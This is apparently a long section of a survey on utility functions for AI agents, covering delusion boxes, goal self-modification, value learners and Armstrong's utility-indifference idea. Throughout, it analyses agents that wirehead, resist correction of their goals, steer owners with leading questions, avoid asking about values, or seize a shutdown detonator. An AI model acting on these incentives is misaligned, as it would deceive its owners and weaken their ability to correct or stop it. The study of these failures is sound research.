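With the box switched on, the agent has to calculate s from its last real observations, and each random flip it misses can throw off later estimates. Under Hibbard's rules, the probability that it infers s correctly is 0.96 seven steps after the last real observation, about 0.72 after 70 steps, and 0.51 after 350 steps, which is barely better than chance. The agent's utility follows the same decline one step later. The box's display can't make up for this, because the utility function refers to r and the agent knows that the box doesn't change r, so it leaves the box off.

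In a second example, the utility function refers to a variable that the agent can observe. This variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value, and the agent gets utility 1 if it predicted the value one step earlier. The agent can be sure of three predictions out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box on, the average falls to 0.5.

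This case is closer to the goal-seeking agent's mistake, since the specification could easily have matched the observation instead of the underlying variable. The agent can tell the observation from the variable because the observation returns to its earlier value when the tampering stops.

### Where model-based utility runs out

Hibbard acknowledged that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents. In both, the agent's actions don't affect the hidden variables, so it never has to choose between doing useful work and observing accurately.

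The agent values accurate observations only because the environment keeps changing in ways it can't predict. If the chance of a random flip were 0, it could learn the rules, note the current state and calculate r correctly forever. It would then be indifferent to the box. This is less dangerous than being drawn to it, but a designer could no longer rely on the agent to keep observing the environment. *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* therefore lists some foreknowledge of a stochastic environment among the conditions for Hibbard's result, along with a utility function that replaces rewards and is defined in terms of the agent's own model.

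The specification causes more trouble, because a learned model might contain no variable that fits it, or several. In the three-variable example, a second unobserved variable would make "the environment variable that is not observed" ambiguous. Hibbard says that the agent may then fail, or may keep learning to try to find a match. He considers the problem manageable for machines that act in the physical world, because their designers know that it contains people, buildings and bank accounts to refer to. An agent in a wholly unknown environment couldn't have a model-based utility function. He adds that rewards have the same difficulty, because a designer who relies on them must already know that the environment's rewards accurately indicate what the agent should do.

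A specification that matches an agent's model well may later stop matching it. Hibbard expects most real agents to keep revising their models after training, and a revision can change what the specification refers to. De Blanc's method of translating a utility function from one model to another addresses this problem.

Mennen proposed a related utility function that doesn't depend on choosing a single model. It takes as its input a program q that could be running the world, together with the agent's actions:

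value of a policy = Σ 2^(−length of q) × U(q, actions)

where the sum covers every program that fits the observations so far. Everything that happens follows from the program and the actions, so U can score events that the agent never sees. According to Mennen, this removes the danger of wireheading. It also makes enormous demands on U, which has to accept any program whatsoever, work out what happens inside it and decide how desirable that is. Where Hibbard needs to find John Smith in one learned model, Mennen needs to find him in all of them, including programs that represent people in ways no designer has imagined. Everitt and Hutter later put Hibbard's argument into a more formal setting, in which the agent learns about its utility function from rewards.

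### When the agent can rewrite its own goal

An agent that declines the delusion box might still change its utility function to one that favors the box. Hibbard examined this possibility by letting each decision select both an action and the policy the agent will follow from the next step on. His Proposition 4 states that the agent always selects its current policy again. If another policy were strictly better, it would have to do better after at least one possible next observation, but the current policy already takes the best available option there. The proof assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The agent can still improve its predictions, because it tests them against past observations and not by how much utility they predict.

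Everitt and colleagues examined the question more closely in 2016. In their model, an action again has two parts, one that affects the world and one that sets the agent's next policy or utility function. They give the agent more power than any real machine would have, since it can make any change at any time and knows what the change will do. Their example is a chess program that receives reward for winning and submits its moves as text. Through a bug in the interface, it can also submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

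Whether the agent submits the command depends on its value function, the quantity it maximizes when it compares actions. A value function must specify which utility function evaluates future events and which policy chooses later actions. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways to specify these.

A hedonistic agent judges each future event by the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but assumes it will keep following its current policy whatever changes it makes to itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that changing itself will change how it behaves.

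Suppose the courier robot averages a utility of 0.8 per step from deliveries and discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9. It can make its utility function always return 1, but it will then stop delivering from the next step on.

| Value function | Judges the future by | Predicts later actions from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the future utility function | the current policy, or the changed one in a variant | 8 | 10 |
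| Ignorant | the current utility function | the current policy | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | the current utility function | the changed policy | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic robot rewrites its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for every hedonistic agent, because a utility of 1 at every step gives the largest possible total, which is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in this case. Afterwards the robot might do nothing at all, or it might care only about surviving with its new utility function intact, which could make it hard to stop. This is the agent Welch had in mind, one that works to raise the output of its own calculator.

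The ignorant robot has no motive either to rewrite its goal or to avoid rewriting it, because it expects the same deliveries in both cases. It could therefore ruin itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers can easily produce such an agent if they assume that its actions cannot affect its program. Their examples of accidental self-modification include a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

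The realistic robot does not change its goal. If it did, it would still make the present delivery, worth 0.8, but would then do nothing more that its current utility function values. The general theorem applies to an agent whose first policy is optimal by the realistic value function. It states that every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, in every situation that the agent actually reaches. The proof goes one step at a time. If a new policy would act worse than the original after some possible next observation, adopting it has a lower expected value, so an agent that has acted optimally up to that point won't adopt it.

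This improves on Hibbard's result in how it handles ties. Hibbard's agent keeps its policy when a change would make no difference, so his proposition shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. The proposition even applies to the ignorant robot, which would be safe as long as it broke every tie in favor of staying the same. The 2016 theorem rules out every harmful change, however the agent breaks ties. It still allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the program faster, and designers don't have to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function.

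This amounts to a proof of Dewey's first claim, that the agent will not rewrite U, provided the agent is realistic. The theorem doesn't extend to his claim about sensors. A realistic chess program won't change its utility function, but if that function is the reward it receives, it may still alter the chessboard program so that it reports a win. The utility function itself has to protect against this, as in Hibbard's proposal.

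Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since the realistic value function measures just that. The guarantee is also unwelcome if the original function is wrong, because the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct the function. The agent may also remove any random exploration its designers built in if exploring lowers its expected utility.

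The theorem also depends on perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have slightly wrong values, hold an inaccurate model of the environment or discount the future incorrectly. It finds that self-modification can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially and can gradually misalign an agent that started out aligned. Every real machine has some of these imperfections, so a designer can't infer from the 2016 result that an agent with only small imperfections is nearly safe.

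Recent work on learning systems describes another way self-modification can go wrong. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws on a conflict that Wang and colleagues identified in 2025. A change that raises an agent's expected performance can also enlarge the range of hypotheses it considers so much that it can no longer generalize from a limited amount of feedback. Such an agent could keep its goal and still lose the ability to learn from correction. The idealized agents of 2012 and 2016 never face this problem because they evaluate every change correctly in advance.

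### AIXI with any utility function

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) took up some mathematical questions that Dewey's formula left open. They wanted a version of AIXI whose goal a user can specify. Their agent keeps AIXI's prior over environments and maximizes the expected value of a utility function defined on complete histories, including infinite ones.

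For some utility functions, no best policy exists. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better than pressing now, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Mennen described the same problem in 2012 and proposed a condition, called continuity, that excludes it. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if events far enough in the future can change the total utility only slightly. Wyeth and Hutter state that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function.

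Discounted sums of utility meet the condition automatically. If each step's utility lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, all the steps after the first 100 together add less than 0.0003 to the total, which has a maximum of 10. The condition excludes some goals that are easy to state, such as eventually delivering a parcel, with no deadline.

AIXI's prior creates another difficulty. Some of the programs it includes eventually stop printing observations, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. The usual version of AIXI needs no special treatment for this, because it counts no further rewards after the observations stop. A general utility function, however, must assign a value to histories that break off.

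One interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, and gives each finite history its own utility. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for equating the missing probability with a risk of death, and propose that it could equally well represent complete ignorance about what comes next. Under this second interpretation, the agent evaluates its policy by the worst possible way of assigning the missing probability to possible continuations. The Choquet integral, a form of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to 1, gives this worst-case value.

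If all rewards are zero or more, and zero is possible, the two interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation brings no further reward, just as death would. Otherwise the values can differ, as in one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples. At each step the agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, but choosing 2 carries a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing 1 has a total value of 1. If the end of the interaction is death, always choosing 2 has a value of only 2/3, so the agent chooses 1.

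Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1, the smallest in this environment, at every later step. This adds 2/3 to the value of always choosing 2, for a total of 4/3, so the agent prefers the risky action. The same prior and rewards thus lead to opposite behavior, depending on how the designers interpret a gap in the agent's predictions.

The ignorance interpretation has a computational advantage. Under it, if a program can approximate the utility function from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This isn't true in general when the missing probability is interpreted as the probability of death. But the advantage does not directly improve on Leike and Hutter's result about near-optimal versions of AIXI, and Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies such pessimism.

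Wyeth and Hutter's work also bears on whether utility functions are needed at all. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) specifies the conditions a goal has to meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than confirming or rejecting it. Wyeth and Hutter point out that such results typically assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the future, which an agent that works from its whole history can't assume.

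A user of the generalized AIXI still has to supply the utility function U. In *AGI will have learnt utility functions* (2023), Millidge, like Soares, considers it extremely difficult or impossible to write such a function by hand for a complex goal. He concludes that any machine with such a goal will have to rely on a learned utility function.

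## Agents that keep a probability distribution over utility functions

### Dewey's formula

Dewey's way around writing one complete utility function was to let the agent work with many at once. His value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule that determines, from the evidence, how probable it is that each candidate is the right one. It compares its actions by

expected value of a = Σ P₁(future | h, a) × [ Σ P₂(U | h, a, future) × U(h, a, future) ]

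The outer sum again runs over the possible futures, and the inner sum covers every utility function U in the pool. P₁ gives the probability of each future if the agent takes action a. P₂ gives the probability that U is the correct utility function, given a complete history. The agent scores each possible future with every candidate, averages the scores, weighted by how probable each candidate would be in that future, and then averages over the futures.

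Suppose a household robot has to bring its owner a drink. Its pool contains two utility functions. One gives 1 if the owner gets tea and 0 if the owner gets coffee, and the other does the reverse. The robot considers the tea function correct with probability 0.6 and the coffee function with probability 0.4, so serving tea at once has an expected utility of 0.6 and serving coffee 0.4. The robot can also ask first. The owner always answers truthfully, but both functions subtract 0.1 for asking.

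If the robot asks, the owner says "tea" with probability 0.6 and "coffee" with probability 0.4. If the answer is "tea", P₂ gives the tea function a probability of 1, and serving tea scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the answer is "coffee", serving coffee scores 0.9 in the same way. Asking therefore has an expected score of 0.9, and the robot asks without being told to.

It does so only because the agent evaluates P₂ on the future history, which includes answers it hasn't heard yet. If the robot used its present probabilities throughout, serving coffee would score only 0.4, even after the owner had requested it. Asking and then obeying would score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.42, and the robot would do better to serve tea without asking. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point about a drone that delivers sandwiches, which has to judge each action by the utility function it will have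 after the action.

For any complete history h, the inner sum is a single number, V(h). A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer whose fixed utility function is V. Its designers specify the pool of utility functions and P₂, which together determine V, instead of writing V directly.

### When it pays to ask

The robot asks only while the expected benefit of an answer exceeds the inconvenience of asking, which is 0.1. If the owner's answers are reliable, it stops asking once it considers one of the drinks more than 90% likely to be right. If they are unreliable, following them is worth their reliability minus 0.1, so they have to be right more than 70% of the time to beat serving tea at once. Designers can't rely on this incentive to keep a machine consulting people once it is confident.

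A reader in the online discussion of *Superintelligence 21* objected to averaging over goals. Children who infer what an adult is trying to do seem to settle on the most likely goal, he argued, whereas an agent that averages will do a little for each goal and accomplish nothing useful. But averaging doesn't make the robot mix tea and coffee in one cup, since that would score 0 under both functions. An agent that adopted the more likely function would serve tea at once, because under the tea function asking first would only lower the score by 0.1. Asking is the best action only when the robot averages over both functions.

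The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower an agent's expected utility (London and Mohseni, 2025, *Learning the Value of Value Learning*). This guarantee holds only if the agent's actions don't change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. For a value learner, these states include which utility function is correct. Dewey claimed that his agent could not shift those probabilities in its own favor, but later authors disputed this.

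London and Mohseni prove a related theorem about an agent that has not yet thought its values through. Dewey's agent can only move probability among the utility functions in its pool, but this one can discover distinctions it had never drawn. Suppose a robot values "serve tea" at 0.6 and has never considered milk. It expects that, after reflection, it will value one version, with or without milk, at 0.8 and the other at 0.4, but it doesn't know which. If it acts now, it gets the average of 0.6. If it thinks first, it can choose the version worth 0.8. Under the theorem, refining one of the agent's best options in this way has a strictly positive expected value, provided that the agent's present valuation equals the valuation it expects to reach and that it is unsure how the reflection will turn out. The calculation doesn't subtract anything for the time or effort of thinking.

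### The sealed envelope

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, restated Dewey's idea with an illustration. Someone writes a set of values on paper, seals it in an envelope, and builds an agent with human-level intelligence whose final goal is to realize those values. The agent hasn't read the paper, but it can form hypotheses about its contents. From other human writings and human behavior, it can infer that the paper is more likely to describe a wish to reduce injustice and suffering than a wish to cover all lakes with plastic bags.

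The agent has a strong reason to find out what the letter says, because knowing would help it pursue almost any goal the letter might contain. It also has a reason to be careful until then. More resources would help with most goals, but an agent that gives enough probability to values involving human welfare would not turn the planet into computing hardware, because doing so might permanently destroy what the letter asks it to promote. Bostrom compares the agent to a barge pulled by several tugboats. Each boat pulls toward one hypothesis about the final value, and more probable hypotheses have more powerful engines.

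His version of the formula replaces histories with possible worlds:

expected value of a = Σ P(w | E, a) × [ Σ U(w) × P(𝒱(U) | w) ]

Here w is a possible world, E is the agent's evidence, and 𝒱(U) is the proposition that U meets what Bostrom calls the value criterion. In the illustration, the criterion is that the letter describes U. This notation makes clear that P₂ is the probability of a claim about a utility function, such as the claim that it represents a certain person's preferences. A utility function can't have a probability by itself because it is neither true nor false. If the description of a world includes every fact relevant to values, the criterion either holds for U in that world or doesn't, so the last factor is 1 or 0. The agent's uncertainty about values then becomes uncertainty about which world it is in. Learning changes the agent's beliefs about its final goal, but not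 the goal itself.

The envelope example also shows how hard it is to make a machine's goal refer to the right thing. The goal has to refer to the letter as it was at a particular time. Otherwise the agent could overwrite the letter with something easier to satisfy, such as the wish that for every integer there be a larger one. Specifying the time raises the same problem, because an agent that defines time by a certain clock can move the clock's hands. In practice there would be no letter, and the agent would have to infer the values from something that contains them implicitly, such as human brains. Bostrom adds that a superintelligent machine would easily understand what the writer meant. The difficulty is making it pursue that meaning rather than some other reading of the words.

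### How much P₂ has to do

Dewey stated this condition more explicitly in the published paper than in his draft. In the abstract of the April 2011 draft, which Tyler (2011) posted to an online forum, he concluded that the design conditions for value learners were "in some ways less demanding" than for other agents. In the published abstract, he wrote that value learners can learn any utility function if their designers tell them what counts as evidence for it. He also conceded that the formula is not a full design.

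Another reader of *Superintelligence 21* asked how anyone would implement the probability distribution, and why the pool should contain an adequate utility function at all. Both questions are hard to answer. P₂ has to specify what every possible history implies about every candidate. If the owner wants water but the robot's only candidates are tea and coffee, the robot cannot learn this from any answer the owner gives, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. Bostrom therefore requires a pool wide enough to justify confidence that at least one function in it represents the intended values well.

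A dispute in the same discussion shows how much depends on P₂. Suppose a machine's owner sometimes calls its actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might try to hear the word as often as possible. *Superintelligence 21* explains that a value learner would instead treat the word as evidence of something hidden, and tricking the owner into saying it would only make it worse evidence. One reader replied that the word is what makes an action a positive example, so forcing the owner to say it is a perfectly valid way to generalize from the examples. Each side is right for some version of P₂ that Dewey's formula allows. The machine has a reason to make the owner say the word if P₂ depends only on how often the owner says it, but forced praise counts for little if P₂ takes account of why the owner says it.

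Bostrom describes an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky that suggests what a better rule might include. The machine starts with the goal of bringing about a property F, and it knows only that F is probably what the programmers are trying to describe when they talk about friendliness. It gives certain statements a high initial probability, such as that misleading the programmers is unfriendly, but it can revise these probabilities. It also reasons about how the programmers came to say what they said, so that it can recognize a typing error and act on what they meant.

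The framework therefore moves most of the difficulty into P₂ and the pool, as the critics said. This can still help, because a rule about evidence can be much shorter than the values it helps to find. For example, the rule "people usually ask for the drink they want" applies to thousands of drinks that no designer has listed. Much of the later work on value learning is an attempt to supply such a rule, with rewards or human behavior as the evidence.

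### Utility functions without a common scale

Even with a perfect pool and perfect probabilities, the action the formula selects can depend on how each utility function is scaled. Multiplying the coffee function by 10 makes it give 10 for coffee and 0 for tea, but doesn't change the preferences it represents. Serving coffee at once is now worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, while serving tea is still worth 0.6, so with no chance to ask, the robot switches from tea to coffee.

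In the standard theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a utility function represents preferences among gambles. Multiplying all its values by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change how it ranks the gambles. The choice of unit therefore makes no difference to an agent with only one utility function, but it matters when an agent averages several. If the coffee function is multiplied by 20, for example, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 18 = 7.74, while serving coffee without asking is worth 8, so the agent no longer has a reason to ask.

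Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, a note on a problem discussed at a MIRI workshop, worked out exactly what the choice of scale does. They first rescale every utility function so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1. They then multiply each function's prior probability by the factor that the rescaling removed, and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. They call the result the function's loudness. When the coffee function is 10 times larger, its loudness is

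(0.4 × 10) / (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.87

The robot behaves as if the two functions were on the same scale and it considered coffee 87% likely. Only the product of each utility function's probability and scale affects the agent's decisions, although designers seem to choose the two separately. The 87% figure looks like a probability, but it is not a degree of belief because it depends on how the designers scaled the functions.

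Fallenstein and Stiennon considered whether intuition could set the relative scales of the utility functions. People have intuitions about how probable a hypothesis is, but it is much less clear that they have intuitions about how strong preferences are under one hypothesis compared with another. Fallenstein and Stiennon found no canonical basis for this comparison when an agent is learning someone else's preferences.

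Evidence can make up for a bad choice of scale. An observation that is ten times more likely if the owner wants tea exactly cancels the factor of 10 on the coffee function. The scale therefore matters most for decisions an agent makes before it has much evidence, including the irreversible ones that Bostrom's agent is supposed to avoid. That agent leaves the planet alone only if the utility functions that involve human welfare have a large enough scale.

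### Borrowing from moral philosophy

The philosopher William MacAskill studied a similar problem in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), which Fallenstein and Stiennon cite. A person unsure which moral theory is correct could give each theory a probability and choose the action with the highest average "choice-worthiness", meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. This rule has the same form as Dewey's inner sum and needs a common scale for the same reason. MacAskill argued that intuition often provides grounds for comparing theories.

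One might compare two moral theories by finding a case on which they agree and using it as the common unit. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that the result depends heavily on the case chosen. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by well-being per person. If both theories assign the same stakes to worlds with a single person, total utilitarianism will settle almost every real decision that affects population size, even for someone who thinks it improbable, because real populations run to billions. If they agree instead about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will settle almost everything.

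A normalization makes some statistical property equal for every utility function, which avoids having to choose a case. All the methods below cancel the factor of 10 applied to the coffee function, so the robot prefers tea again. They give different results when the functions have different shapes.

| Method | What it makes equal | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Best score minus worst score | Ignores everything between the extremes |
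| Max-mean | Best score minus average score | Gives extra weight to functions with a few terrible options |
| Mean-min | Average score minus worst score | Gives extra weight to functions with a few wonderful options |
| Mean absolute difference | Average gap between two options | Equalizes the chance of changing a decision, whatever is at stake |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the average score | Can reverse a choice when an unrelated option appears |
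| Bargaining | Gains, according to a rule for fair negotiation | Makes each function's scale depend on all the others |

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge the statistical methods by whether theories with equal probability have equal influence on decisions. Range normalization fails badly on their example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalization makes a lie under the second theory as bad as the ten billion lives of agony under the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family.

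Range normalization and variance normalization can give the same utility functions different weights. With 100 options, one utility function might give 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest, while another gives 1 to one option, 0 to another and 0.5 to the other 98. Both have a range of 1, but their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances) are 0.5 and about 0.07. Variance normalization therefore makes the second function count about seven times as much, relative to the first, as range normalization does.

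Two formal arguments support normalizing by variance. In the first, a utility function over n options is a point in n-dimensional space. A function that scores all options equally has no influence on decisions, and the straight-line distance from the nearest such function is proportional to the standard deviation. Other definitions of distance lead to normalizing by range or by the average distance from the median. The second argument is about how much each theory gains, by its own standard, when the decision-maker becomes very slightly more confident in it. Only variance normalization makes this gain equal for all theories. The three philosophers tentatively conclude that variance is the best statistical method, but Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work had in a certain sense failed, since it produced no clear winner.

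Every statistical method also requires a choice of which options to count. Suppose the robot can serve tea, coffee or cocoa, but normalizes only over whichever two drinks are available. Each function then gives 1 to the drink it ranks higher and 0 to the other. A function with probability 0.4 ranks cocoa over coffee over tea, another with probability 0.3 ranks tea over cocoa over coffee, and a third with probability 0.3 ranks coffee over tea over cocoa. Coffee beats tea by 0.7 to 0.3, cocoa beats coffee by 0.7 to 0.3, and tea beats cocoa by 0.6 to 0.4, so the robot's choices form a cycle.

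MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to normalize over all the decisions the agent might ever face, weighted by the probability it originally assigned to facing each one. This avoids the circularity and allows a decision to matter more under one theory than under another. They admit that people would find this hard to apply, but reply that they are defining the correct choice, not a method for finding it. That reply is less useful to the designer of a value learner, who needs something the machine can at least approximate.

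### Later results

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) took a step toward such a procedure by applying variance normalization to agents that make a series of decisions. The agent learns how valuable each action is under each theory and scales these values by their expected variance over time. If every theory ranks one option above another, so does the combined score, a property known as the Pareto principle. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change the agent's choice among the others, and the paper suggests that this may be unavoidable. Armstrong's post supports this suggestion, since a normalization that respects the Pareto principle can be immune to irrelevant options only if it lets a single utility function dictate every choice. Any such method is also vulnerable to lying, which is a drawback if people report their own preferences to the agent.

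In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that the right decision rule depends on whether the moral theories only rank options, also measure how much better one option is than another, or measure this on a scale the theories share. A value learner with ordinary utility functions is in the second case unless its designers can justify a common scale.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) mathematically defines fanaticism as a theory dominating decisions despite its low probability. To limit the damage from a badly scaled function, it proposes replacing the average with a median, or with a mean that leaves out the most extreme scores. This protection could make a value learner less cautious. If the household robot weights each score by its function's probability, the median score for serving tea at once is 1, because the tea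 function has more than half the probability. Asking scores 0.9 under both functions, so a robot that maximizes the median would serve tea without asking.

It may also be possible to measure how strong preferences are. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that such choices show only the direction of a preference. Someone may choose apples over oranges and bananas over grapes without revealing which preference is stronger. The paper uses response times and agreement among annotators as indirect measures of strength. These measures could help an agent learn the relative sizes of the differences within one person's utility function. They would provide a common scale across hypotheses only if the designers assumed that, say, a quick answer indicates equally strong preferences under all of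 them.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) considers methods that adjust the credence in each moral theory to the context, and proves that a class of them violates the Pareto principle. Suppose two theories score one action at 0.9 and 0.1, and a second action at 1 and 0.2. Both theories rank the second action higher. But a method that relies entirely on the first theory to judge the first action, and entirely on the second theory to judge the second, scores the actions 0.9 and 0.2 and chooses the first. Dewey's formula allows the same reversal, because P₂ depends on the history, which includes the agent's own actions.

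## Agents that can influence what they learn to value

### When an agent can move its own probabilities

A value learner scores each possible future by the utility functions that would be probable in that future. It might therefore try to bring about a future in which an easily satisfied function looks correct. Dewey responded to this worry in a footnote, writing that if the probabilities obey the probability axioms, the agent cannot purposefully raise or lower the probability of any utility function.

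For each action, the axioms guarantee only that the agent's average posterior for a utility function equals the probability it assigned to that function conditional on taking that action. Whether this probability is the same for every action depends on what makes a utility function the correct one.

Suppose the household robot again gives the tea function a probability of 0.6. The coffee machine is failing, so a cup of coffee is worth only 0.5 under the coffee function, while a cup of tea is worth 1 under the tea function. The robot can ask "What would you like?", which always gets a true answer. It can also ask "Tea, as usual?", and an owner who wants coffee will agree to tea three times out of four. Asking carries no penalty.

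If the correct function is the one that matches what the owner wanted before the robot spoke, the open question is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The leading question gets a yes with probability 0.9, but the owner wanted tea in only two-thirds of those cases, so it is worth 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65. The robot therefore asks the open question. Its average posterior for the tea function is 0.6 with either question, as Dewey claimed.

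Now suppose the designers define the correct function as whatever the owner answers. The open question is still worth 0.8, but the leading question is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, because every yes makes tea correct. The probabilities still obey the axioms. Dewey's claim therefore holds if the agent's actions do not affect which function is correct, and fails otherwise. Designers can easily end up defining correctness by the owner's answers, because a machine can record those but cannot observe what the owner wants.

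### Cake or Death

Armstrong called this kind of manipulation "motivated value selection". It arises because an agent that is learning values already has some, and these affect how it learns the rest. The agent could choose whom to ask, or ask when people are tired. It could also exploit how people react to examples. Many people judge diverting a train so that it kills one person differently from pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalizes from examples could present whichever case supports the rule it prefers. In the extreme, it could threaten the people it asks, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

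Armstrong's test case, which he named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, is an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before it acts, it can ask its programmer which utility function is right, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

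In the naive version, the designers make a small mistake in the value-learner formula. They weight the utility functions by the agent's present probabilities instead of the probabilities it would have in the future it is evaluating. The agent knows that it will bake a cake if the programmer says "cake" and kill three people if the programmer says "death", and it considers the two answers equally likely. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, since these score 0.5 × 3 and a cake scores only 0.5 × 1. It therefore calculates

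value of asking = 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1

value of not asking = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

and does not ask. The agent foresees that it would act on the answer, but it judges those later acts by values that the answer would have replaced. An agent with this flaw will generally resist changes to its values. With the correct weights, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks. Armstrong thought the mistake easy to make unawares, and he criticized Dewey's paper for partly mixing the two ways of weighting, because it does not separate worlds that look the same to the agent.

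The sophisticated version uses the correct formula. The only change is that the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will become certain of the cake function and bake one cake, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5 each, and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it again does not ask. The agent knows what it would learn, but this doesn't affect its values until it hears the answer, so it can preserve its uncertainty by staying silent.

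The agent can also have an incentive to ask. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking would still be worth 1.5. It would then give up to 1.5 units of utility to hear an answer it could already predict.

### Conservation of expected ethics

Conservation of expected evidence prevents an ordinary Bayesian agent from behaving like this about matters of fact. Armstrong wanted the same to be true of values. The rules of probability don't ensure this when an action *a* can affect which function is correct, so he made it a requirement that designers have to impose. If C(u) is the claim that *u* is the correct utility function, the requirement is

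expected value of P(C(u)) after action a = P(C(u)), for every u and every a

He called this condition conservation of expected ethics. The sophisticated agent violates it, because asking would raise its expected probability for the cake function from 0.5 to 1. An agent that meets the condition would already be certain of the cake function, so it would bake one cake whether or not it asked and would gain nothing by staying silent. The condition still allows an agent to learn a great deal. When both answers are equally likely, asking moves the probability of the cake function to either 0 or 1, but its expected probability stays at 0.5.

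This condition is too weak. Suppose the agent knows that it can make either three of one thing or one of another, but won't find out which is the easy one until later, before it has to act. If it learns nothing about values, it will make three of whatever is easy, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It also knows that if it asks about values, a reliable source will reply that the moral value is the hard one. It avoids asking because it would then have to make one of whatever is hard, which is worth only 1.

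The case treats cake and death symmetrically, so the agent's expected probability for each function remains 0.5 whatever it does, and the condition is met. But asking changes how the agent's values depend on the facts. If death turns out to be easy, an agent that has asked will be certain of the cake function, while one that hasn't will still be undecided. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition so that it applies given any fact *h*:

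expected value of P(C(u) | h) after action a = P(C(u) | h)

The agent knows that if death is easy, asking would reduce the probability of the death function to 0. If death is easy, then, that probability must already be 0. The agent will make one of whichever thing is hard in either case, so it has no reason to avoid the question.

An agent that meets this condition and uses the correct formula seeks information about its values only to make better decisions. Armstrong noted that designers might want an agent with a stronger incentive to learn, at least early on, but any added incentive to learn its values would also bring back some incentive to avoid learning. The agent might, for example, avoid people whose opinions would make it less certain of what it had already learned. He also conceded that nobody knew how to build an agent that met the condition, and that requiring it for every possible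 fact might be too strict to be useful. Everitt and Hutter later applied a similar conservation principle to agents that learn from reward.

### Paying an agent to accept new values

Because he could not construct such an agent, Armstrong also proposed a cruder design that changes its utility function outright. It grew out of an earlier idea about shutting machines down, from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), in which he imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong suggested making the AI indifferent by adjusting its utility function so that it valued the detonator working and the detonator failing equally.

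The 2015 design, called value-change indifference, applies this to learning. The agent maximizes a utility function *u* until a signal tells it to switch to another function, *v*. The signal passes through a random process that has a minute chance of blocking it for good. Write u→v for the event that the signal gets through and u→u for the event that the process blocks it. When the signal arrives, the agent's new utility function becomes

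v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

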